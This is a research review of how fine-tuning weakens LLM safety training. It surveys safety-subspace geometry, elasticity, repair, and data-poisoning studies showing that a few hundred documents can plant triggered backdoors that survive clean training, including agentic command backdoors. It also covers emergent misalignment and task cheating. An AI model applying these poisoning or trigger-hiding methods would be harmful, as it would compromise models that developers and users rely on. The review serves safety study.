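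In pruning studies, researchers set some of a model's weights to zero to see what the model loses. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which removing a specific 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

This raises a puzzle about harmless fine-tuning. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the damage to safe behaviour is approximately

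damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's safe answers change when the weights move in each direction. If a few directions account for nearly all of that change, only movement along them does much damage. A random update would barely move the weights in those directions. With 100 sensitive directions among 8 billion weights, only about one part in 80 million of the update's squared length would lie along them. If training on mathematics acted like a random update, it would almost never affect refusals, but harmless data does sometimes weaken them.

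Springer and colleagues propose that an update can start out avoiding the sensitive directions and then curve into them. The gradient changes as the weights move, and that change can point toward the sensitive subspace even when the first gradient did not. Under their assumptions, the distance moved into the subspace grows with the square of training time, t. Since damage grows with the square of that distance, early in training it grows at least in proportion to

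λ γ² t⁴

where λ is the sensitivity of the subspace and γ is the strength of the curving effect. Doubling the training time multiplies this by 16, so a slow start can turn into what looks like a sudden failure. Data that pushes toward the sensitive directions from the first step does damage in proportion to t² instead.

The theorem assumes that γ is above zero, but Springer and colleagues found that calculating the curvature would take too much computation. The theorem therefore describes how fast damage grows if the curving occurs, but doesn't establish that it occurs. Springer and colleagues did measure how far finished updates overlapped with the sensitive directions, for two small models and seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the overlap separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but it failed to identify the damaging set of 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples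 picked by gradient matching. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship between overlap and damage, which is a serious gap because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as a routing problem, in which a model recognises harmful requests in its internal representations and safety training teaches the last layers to turn that recognition into a refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most sensitive direction carried on average 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, peak sensitivity in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

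They also translated each layer's representations into token scores. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. This suggests that fine-tuning overrode the refusal signal without erasing it.

Another of their experiments gives little evidence about where in the network the damage occurred. Copying the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores. Only the conversion to token scores remains after the final layer, so copying that state would restore most of the gap wherever the damage had occurred.

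The 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1's attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, a far larger effect than random Alpaca examples had on Llama-2 in He and colleagues' experiments. The 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data still raised the rate to 52.7%, so resemblance to harmful data affected how much damage occurred but was not necessary for it. A general loss of capability may explain part of these results, since Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 in the same run. That explanation fits Qwen2.5-7B less well, because its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell by less than five points. Under LoRA, 100 examples left both models' attack success rates below 5%.

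Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a different picture of the weights in their paper on the *AsFT* method, short for "anchoring safety in fine-tuning". They subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's and call the result the alignment direction. They then move the weights in a straight line and record how far the weights can move before safety fails. The table gives this distance, in relative units, along the alignment direction and along the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights.

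| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this long, thin safe region a narrow safety basin. The harmful direction is almost at right angles to the alignment direction, so AsFT adds a penalty for movement away from the latter:

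total loss = task loss + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

C⊥ΔW is the part of the update at right angles to the alignment direction, and λ is a setting that controls the strength of the penalty. With 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful, the penalty reduced harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% in Llama-2-7B and from 73.6% to 15.2% in Llama-3-8B, without lowering task accuracy.

The explanation given for why the penalty works is less certain. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, so the penalty may work partly by keeping the whole update small. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues instead penalised movement along the alignment direction, the rate of harmful answers stayed high. But that penalty still allows movement in all the other directions, so the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

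*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the idea that safety has its own subspace, in either weights or internal representations. If ordinary learning uses the same directions as safety, a defence that blocks them will also block useful fine-tuning. In *Safety Offset Learning*, two harmful datasets produced weight changes that were only weakly similar. This is also evidence against a single harmful direction in the weights, although both updates could still share a small, damaging component.

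### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that alignment is fragile because pretraining uses vastly more data than safety training. The paper calls a model elastic if a small amount of further training returns it close to its behaviour before alignment.

Their theorem treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, because probable tokens can have short codes, so the compression rate (compressed length divided by original length) can stand in for the training loss. The theorem involves a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining data, a small dataset D₂, such as the safety data, and an even smaller new dataset D₃. As D₃ grows, the normalised compression rates of the first two, γ₁ and γ₂, change according to

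dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

The vertical bars stand for dataset size, and Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the safety dataset, the compression rate for the safety data changes roughly 10,000 times as fast as the rate for the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull.

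The proof assumes that the distributions of the three datasets are independent, and that the probabilities of different answers in each follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues consider this the main theoretical limitation. Arguably a bigger one is that the model in the theorem learns from all three datasets combined in a single training run. Real models learn from them in sequence, and the theorem has no term for which dataset came last.

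The direction of the change is also unclear. The printed definition subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so a higher value would mean better compression, but the accompanying text treats a higher value as worse. The theorem therefore supports the ratio between the two rates better than it supports the claim that compression gets worse on both datasets.

Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. In the first test, they saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

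The other test fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers or favourable film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive examples started out better, but fell faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which fits the experiments of Bowen and colleagues, where larger models were more vulnerable.

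Other studies contradict the finding that more safety training makes a model less safe after an attack. Hsiung and colleagues found that a Llama-2 model trained on nearly eight times as many safety examples gave fewer unsafe answers after the same attack. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on extra safety examples before fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate was 85.7% with 256 extra safety examples and 59.6% with about 10,000. More safety data gave some protection in both studies, though not much for the amount of data.

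Elasticity also explains little about which examples weaken safety training. The theorem depends on dataset sizes, so it can't account for why 100 selected harmless examples weakened refusals far more than 100 random ones.

### Surprise

How improbable a new text is to the model may help explain why small updates undo safety training. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar question about facts, not safety, by examining how far learning a single text spreads into unrelated contexts.

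They wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of a language model, ranging from true statements to nonsense. Each contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion" or "electrician". One text claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model was more likely to describe sand, polluted water or human skin as vermilion. The researchers call this priming, and measure it as

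priming score = average of [P_after(keyword | test prompt) / P_before(keyword | test prompt)]

where the average covers prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". A score of 1 means no change.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword, in its original context, before training. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while those above that level caused very little. The pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Dividing by a small starting probability doesn't explain it, because the 110 texts that shared a keyword also shared test prompts, and so had the same starting probabilities.

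The relationship between probability and priming was already clear after three exposures spaced 20 batches apart. The main experiments used more exposure, with the text taking one of the eight places in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Priming was weaker across topics, so a text about a colour had much less effect on prompts about countries or jobs.

Sun and colleagues then changed the keyword's probability to see whether priming would change too. They had a model rewrite the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, keeping the content but leading up to the keyword more gradually. The keyword became much less surprising, and the median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in the other two models, which still learned the text. Separately, they discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes. PaLM-2's median priming score fell by 96%, and the model kept nearly all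 of what it had memorised, so the changes that caused priming were at least partly different from those that stored the text.

The study could not explain why improbable texts spread more. One possibility is that the model has to change more to learn them. In PaLM-2, priming did rise with memorisation over the first few steps, but in Llama and Gemma it did not.

If this result also holds for safety, training on harmful answers has wide effects because an aligned model assigns very low probability to their opening words. The same explanation could apply to harmless requests that the model initially refuses, which *Safety Offset Learning* found more damaging to train on than ordinary ones. But low probability can't be the only factor, because in that study two sets of requests that the model initially refused about equally often did very different amounts of damage.

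### What each explanation predicts about repair

If alignment is shallow, starting a damaged model's answers with the right words should be nearly enough to make it safe again. Guo and colleagues tested this without any training, by starting the answers of damaged Llama-3.1 models with a fixed refusal phrase. The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model that had previously seen about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model that had seen 256. The opening words therefore account for nearly all of the damage in the first model and a little over half in the second.

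If safety depends on only a few directions, refusals should be as easy to restore as to remove, because a small correction along those directions would be enough. A low-rank safety gradient could even make repair possible from a single example. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after 5,000. Most of the ability scores they report for the repaired Llama-3.1 models held steady or rose, though one model lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no questions. These tests would not show whether the models had also started refusing harmless requests. Because the harmless fine-tuning never trained the models to comply with harmful requests, damage from harmful examples could be harder to reverse.

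Elasticity fits these results less well. If training toward the pretrained model is easier than training away from it, restoring refusals should take more data than removing them, but here restoring them took a tenth as much or less. However, when Ji and colleagues reversed the order of their film-review experiment, training on negative examples first and positive ones second, the negative behaviour was elastic too. On this view, the effect of whichever small dataset came earlier is easy to undo, and a repaired model would soon lose its refusals again.

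If a model learns most from examples to which it assigns low probability, a few safety examples should quickly repair a model that has learned to comply with harmful requests, because refusals have become improbable. Those examples might also make the model refuse requests it ought to answer.

None of these accounts implies that a repaired model will resist the next round of fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues took Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with extra safety training and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Attack success rates rose from 0% to between 59.6% and 85.7%.

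## Poisoned examples in clean data: count against proportion

The ten-example attacks used datasets that contained nothing else. Developers usually train on far larger datasets, where a few bad examples may be mixed with millions of good ones. Adding enough clean data, meaning data without poisoned or harmful examples, protects a model if its behaviour depends on the proportion of bad examples. If its behaviour depends on their number instead, making the dataset a hundred times larger with clean data would not make the model any safer.

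A poisoned example is one that somebody places in the training data to teach an unwanted behaviour. Much of the evidence on poisoned examples comes from backdoors, which are unwanted behaviours that appear only when a particular feature, the trigger, is in the prompt. Backdoors suit this question because researchers can compare the same model's answers with and without the trigger.

### A fixed number of documents

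Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The datasets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination with three random seeds.

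The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Researchers can measure this during pretraining, but they can detect a backdoor that removes refusals only after a model has learned to refuse. The measure was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

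A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, their share of the training data was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard 12 billion training tokens, a share nearly 22 times as large, and the attack worked about equally well.

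"Near-constant" is a fair but loose description. The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents for every model, so it could double from the smallest model to the largest without these results revealing it. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Even so, a filter that removed 99% of a large poisoned set could leave enough documents to create such a backdoor.

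In a second group of experiments, Souly and colleagues varied how the poison was spread over training. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and these batches appeared every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given share of poisoned examples per batch, the spacing of the batches made little difference. When the share was higher, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same attack success rate.

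The number of gradient steps may explain this. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 1,024 poisoned examples are spread over ten batches at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. If so, the number of examples matters partly because it determines the number of steps. The amount of clean training beforehand didn't seem to matter, since checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches all learned the backdoor from about four fully poisoned batches.

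Fine-tuning gave a similar result with a more serious behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and without the trigger the model still refused. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Its attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the size of the dataset, and lowering it from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

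They fitted an equation to the Llama results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β at an 80% success rate gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the size of the dataset matters little. Such equations are more reliable for the trend than for the number of poisoned examples needed. The one for GPT-3.5 Turbo predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, but the runs needed 50 to 90.

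### What later clean training removes

In those datasets, the model saw poisoned and clean examples together. Clean training afterwards can also weaken a backdoor, but the speed varies greatly. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate fell slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took several times as much clean data as the last. Backdoors from three ways of mixing in the poison all started near 100% attack success, then faded at different rates. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero.

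Clean data that trains directly against the behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned to switch to German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30% but did not remove the backdoor completely. Preference training on clean safety data can also deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), it did so after 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 fine-tuning examples had raised the attack success rate above 90%.

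A backdoor from pretraining can survive much more clean training than this. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request.

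They drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the command. This is a reasonable measure of the danger because an attacker may get many attempts, but it gives far higher success rates than averaging over single answers. The table shows both measures after all the clean training, averaged over three seeds.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one of 32 answers | Average over single answers |
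|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Larger models kept more of the backdoor, but results varied widely between seeds. The three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of answers.

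The clean training stages barely weakened the strongest backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file path, the success rate over 32 answers was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. This is probably because the model almost never issued the command on ordinary tasks, so training on more of those tasks did little to make the command less probable. In the German experiment, by contrast, the clean examples penalised the behaviour that the trigger produced.

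A 0.1% share is a lot of poison, about 100 million tokens in this case. When Hu and colleagues used less, the effect nearly disappeared. In one 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string as its trigger, the attack's success rate over 32 answers was 20.0% at the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. With 250 documents, the rate was 0% in all five models they tested, which covered both triggers and all three sizes.

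Document length may partly explain why this result seems to conflict with the success of 250 documents in the earlier pretraining experiments. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held only about an eighth as much text as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' backdoor also had to carry over from web text to an agent's commands, which is harder than producing gibberish.

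In these experiments, the same number of poisoned documents also gave different results in different models. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model (trained on 15 billion tokens), 20.8% for the middle one (40 billion) and 0.8% for the largest (100 billion). Each figure comes from a single run. At the full dose, three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so chance could account for much of the difference between models.

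Poison without a trigger seems to fade more easily. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined poison that makes a model prefer one named entity to another on any prompt. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference by 18.6 points, of which 7.4 remained after clean fine-tuning. Poisoning 0.001% raised it by 3.0 points, of which 1.8 remained. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect, compared with about 40% for the smallest model. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for triggered backdoors.

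### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which adding clean data makes a fixed set of poisoned examples more effective. The name refers to the claim in homeopathy, a pseudoscience, that diluting a remedy strengthens it.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 lists, none containing any German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then mixed these lists with 100,000 that the uninstructed model had written for other users or for no named user. A model fine-tuned on the mixture answered 72.0% of Michael's ordinary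 questions in German and none of anybody else's.

The extra training that came with the larger dataset doesn't explain the result, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists gave at most 4.0%. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate rose to 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned, then fell to zero when all of them were. A second set of runs with 30% poisoned gave 36.7%, so the peak rate is uncertain.

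Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three experiments without subliminal learning. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Experiment | Trigger | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists (Qwen3-8B) | A user's name | 0% (5,000 examples) | 72.0% (same 5,000, plus 100,000 clean) |
| Old bird names (Qwen3-8B) | A user's name | 8.1% (600 examples) | 71.9% (same 600, plus 20,000 clean) |
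| Cheating on tasks (Qwen3-8B) | An inoculation prompt | 6.7% (970 examples) | 15.7% (194, plus 776 clean) |
| Image classifier | A white patch | 9.8% (500 images) | 60.5% (same 500, plus 9,000 clean) |

In the second experiment, the poisoned examples answered requests for a bird's name with names from an 1838 book that have been out of use since the 19th century. The clean examples used names from the same book that are still current. After training on both, the model often answered Michael's questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century. The rates come from a lenient judge model. One of the researchers reread 220 of the answers that the judge had counted, all from a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. A stricter reader found fewer. The true rise is probably smaller than the table suggests, but half of it would still be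 large.

The third experiment, the most relevant to safety, used an inoculation prompt, which developers use as a defence. This is an instruction, added during training, that asks for the unwanted behaviour so that the model learns it as a response to that instruction. The poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks under such a prompt. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Replacing four-fifths of the cheating examples with clean ones more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the inoculation prompt was present. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before any fine-tuning. Part of the rise comes from reporting each run at its worst point in training, which raised the rate to 5.4% even for models trained only on clean data. A developer who tested a model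 trained only on the cheating examples could still miss most of the problem.

The image classifier is a small network that had already learned to read handwritten digits. The poisoned images showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The test used patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits the network had never seen poisoned. The network read these as 7 far more often after training on additional images of 0 to 4 with no patch and correct labels. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate to 6.2%.

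The results for the digits 0 to 4 help explain the role of the clean images. When trained only on poisoned images, the network classified nearly all of these digits as 7 when they had a patch, but it also misclassified 83.5% of those without one. It had learned to label these digits 7 regardless of the patch. Adding clean images corrected this error and left the patch as the only feature that could explain the false labels. The backdoor then applied to any digit with a patch.

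Further tests by Clarke and colleagues varied one ingredient at a time:

- **The trigger.** Removing the names from all the number lists reduced German answers to zero in every one of nine settings, including some that had exceeded 90%.
- **The kind of clean data.** Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca also gave zero. In the cheating experiment, the misalignment rate fell from 15.7% with closely matched clean data to 9.7% with Alpaca and 6.0% with school mathematics.
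- **The number of poisoned examples.** With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 gave 18.0% German answers, 1,500 gave 70.0% and 5,000 gave 72.0%.
- **The optimiser.** With plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, the model never learned to answer in German.

Too much clean data can reverse the benefit to the attacker. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% when there were 200,000, at which point fewer than one batch in three contained a poisoned list on average. Clarke and colleagues suggest a minimum of about one poisoned example per batch, but this can't be a general rule, because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretraining with 250 documents spread over far more than 250 batches.

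### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues propose a simple statistical model of why this happens. Every poisoned list has two features: it belongs to a number task, and it comes from Michael. The student model could attribute the German trait to either. Let x be the part it attributes to the task and y the part it attributes to the trigger, with the full trait set to 1. The student chooses x and y to minimise

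n_p(1 − x − y)² + q n_c x² + a x² + c y²

The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned examples, which carry the whole trait. The second is the error on the n_c clean examples, which have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait. The factor q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that match the poison in everything but the trigger. The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model. A name is a much weaker signal than a whole task, so the model has to change more to attribute the trait to the name, and c is much larger than a.

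Setting both derivatives to zero and solving for y gives the trigger's part, L:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

In ordinary conversation there is no number task, so L is also how much of the trait Michael would see. Take a = 50, c = 1,500, n_p = 5,000 and q = 1. Without clean data,

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

so nearly all of the trait goes to the task and disappears when the conversation is about something else. With 100,000 clean examples,

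L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

The clean examples already penalize attributing the poisoned responses to the task, and adding more can't raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), or 0.77 here. With 500 poisoned examples, the ceiling is 0.25, which fits the finding that clean data can't make up for too few poisoned examples. The values of a and c are illustrative, not estimated, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% isn't evidence for the model. Its support comes from the shapes of the curves and the effects of removing the trigger or changing the clean data.

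Several results don't fit the formula. It implies that no amount of poison alone can raise L above a/(a + c), about 0.03 here, but Gemma-3-4b-it began answering Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. The formula also implies that more of both kinds of data always strengthens the backdoor. But in an experiment with number lists from a misaligned model, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples gave a misalignment rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave 26%. The regression has no batches or optimiser, and both affected the experiments.

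The effect also concerns how far a behaviour spreads, which limits what it implies for other attacks. All four experiments tested something the poisoned examples did not show directly, either German in conversation after training on numbers or the wrong label on a new digit. Souly and colleagues tested the same behaviour that their poisoned examples displayed, so the model had less to infer. Their fine-tuning data also contained one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example. The model therefore always had some contrast to learn from, and more clean data may have added little.

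### When dilution works

Dilution works best when the clean data contradict the poison, and a trigger can prevent this. Removing the trigger from the regression leaves only the task to carry the trait, and the solution becomes

x = n_p / (n_p + q n_c + a)

With closely matched clean data (q = 1) and a small a, this is the poison's share of the dataset, or about 0.05 for 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. The same poisoned examples gave 0.76 with a trigger. Without one, the clean examples nearly cancel them out, because the model sees similar prompts with and without the trait and can't tell them apart. With unrelated clean data (q = 0), the clean examples drop out of the formula. That may be why Bowen and colleagues could make models more harmful by mixing a small number of harmful examples without a trigger into thousands of book passages.

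Subliminal learning without a trigger is highly sensitive to dilution. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which replacing a quarter of the data with data from a model without the trait nearly eliminated the trait's transmission. The formula predicts that three-quarters of the trait would remain, so it greatly understates the effect. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about data that shifts a model's attitude to a chosen person or thing, also reports that the percentage of poisoned examples matters more than the count. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each. The formula predicts this result, but it could also occur if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough to produce the full effect.

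The clearest comparison keeps the dilution constant and changes only whether the poisoned examples include a trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, which made 19% to 25% of its answers to other questions misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instruction examples reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. They then repeated the diluted run with an inoculation prompt added only to the poisoned examples. The rate was again close to the original model's when they tested without the prompt, but 49% to 54% when they included it. Testing with ordinary prompts alone would not show that dilution had removed the behaviour in the first run but only hidden it in the second.

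Clean examples can weaken a triggered behaviour if they carry the trigger too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* finds that putting the inoculation prompt on harmless examples can reduce the unwanted trait even when the prompt is present, because the prompt then predicts the trait less reliably. Developers can do this with a prompt they wrote themselves, but they usually won't know an attacker's trigger.

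Dilution appears to work in preference data, even though the poison there has a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite a finding by Rando and Tramèr that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data fails to create a backdoor that works on harmful requests in general. The preference data in this case trains a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers, so the poison acts only indirectly and may need to be stronger. But the 5% threshold doesn't show that proportion matters rather than count, because 5% of a fixed-size dataset is also a fixed number of examples. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work on poisoning after pretraining, including Rando and Tramèr's, did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data to test which one matters.

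## How much narrow bad data makes a model broadly misaligned

Emergent misalignment spreads far beyond the behaviour in the training data, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. How much bad data this takes depends heavily on the good data mixed in with it, and some bad examples contribute far more than others.

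### The insecure-code experiment and later datasets

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model misaligned, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the prompts explained that it was for educational purposes. Insecure code therefore seems to have this effect only when the model learns to give it to people who have not asked for it.

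The size of the effect depends on the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study's 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that its researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that wrong advice in any of eight fields caused more misalignment than insecure code did, whether the errors were obvious or subtle. Correct advice caused none. The fields included health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, they used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions and to give each question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned models on these sets of answers, then asked them 44 other questions and counted the responses that showed an intent to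 harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect is not simply a loss of refusals.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though a reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy for a model to learn, perhaps because pretraining has already given it a representation of that behaviour.

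Much smaller models are also susceptible. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) studied models with as few as 500 million parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 11 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the OpenAI team's wrong advice, and all became misaligned.

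### Thresholds in mixed datasets

Wang and colleagues built datasets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of good and bad answers to find out how much bad data makes a model misaligned. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. The test may explain part of the difference, since nearly a quarter of its 44 questions were about health.

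*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) found a higher threshold in a similar experiment. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on sets of 6,000 examples in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were wrong, with three runs of each mixture. In finance, health and law, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, while in code no mixture had any effect.

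That paper contradicts itself on small amounts of bad data. Its conclusion describes a dramatic drop in safety when 10% of the data is wrong, but its results describe the effect of 10% to 25% as insignificant. The results are more reliable, but the study used the original GPT-4o as its baseline instead of a model fine-tuned entirely on correct answers, so small differences could come from fine-tuning itself. It also tested the models at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable next token. This could hide misalignment that appears in only a minority of sampled answers, which might explain the higher threshold.

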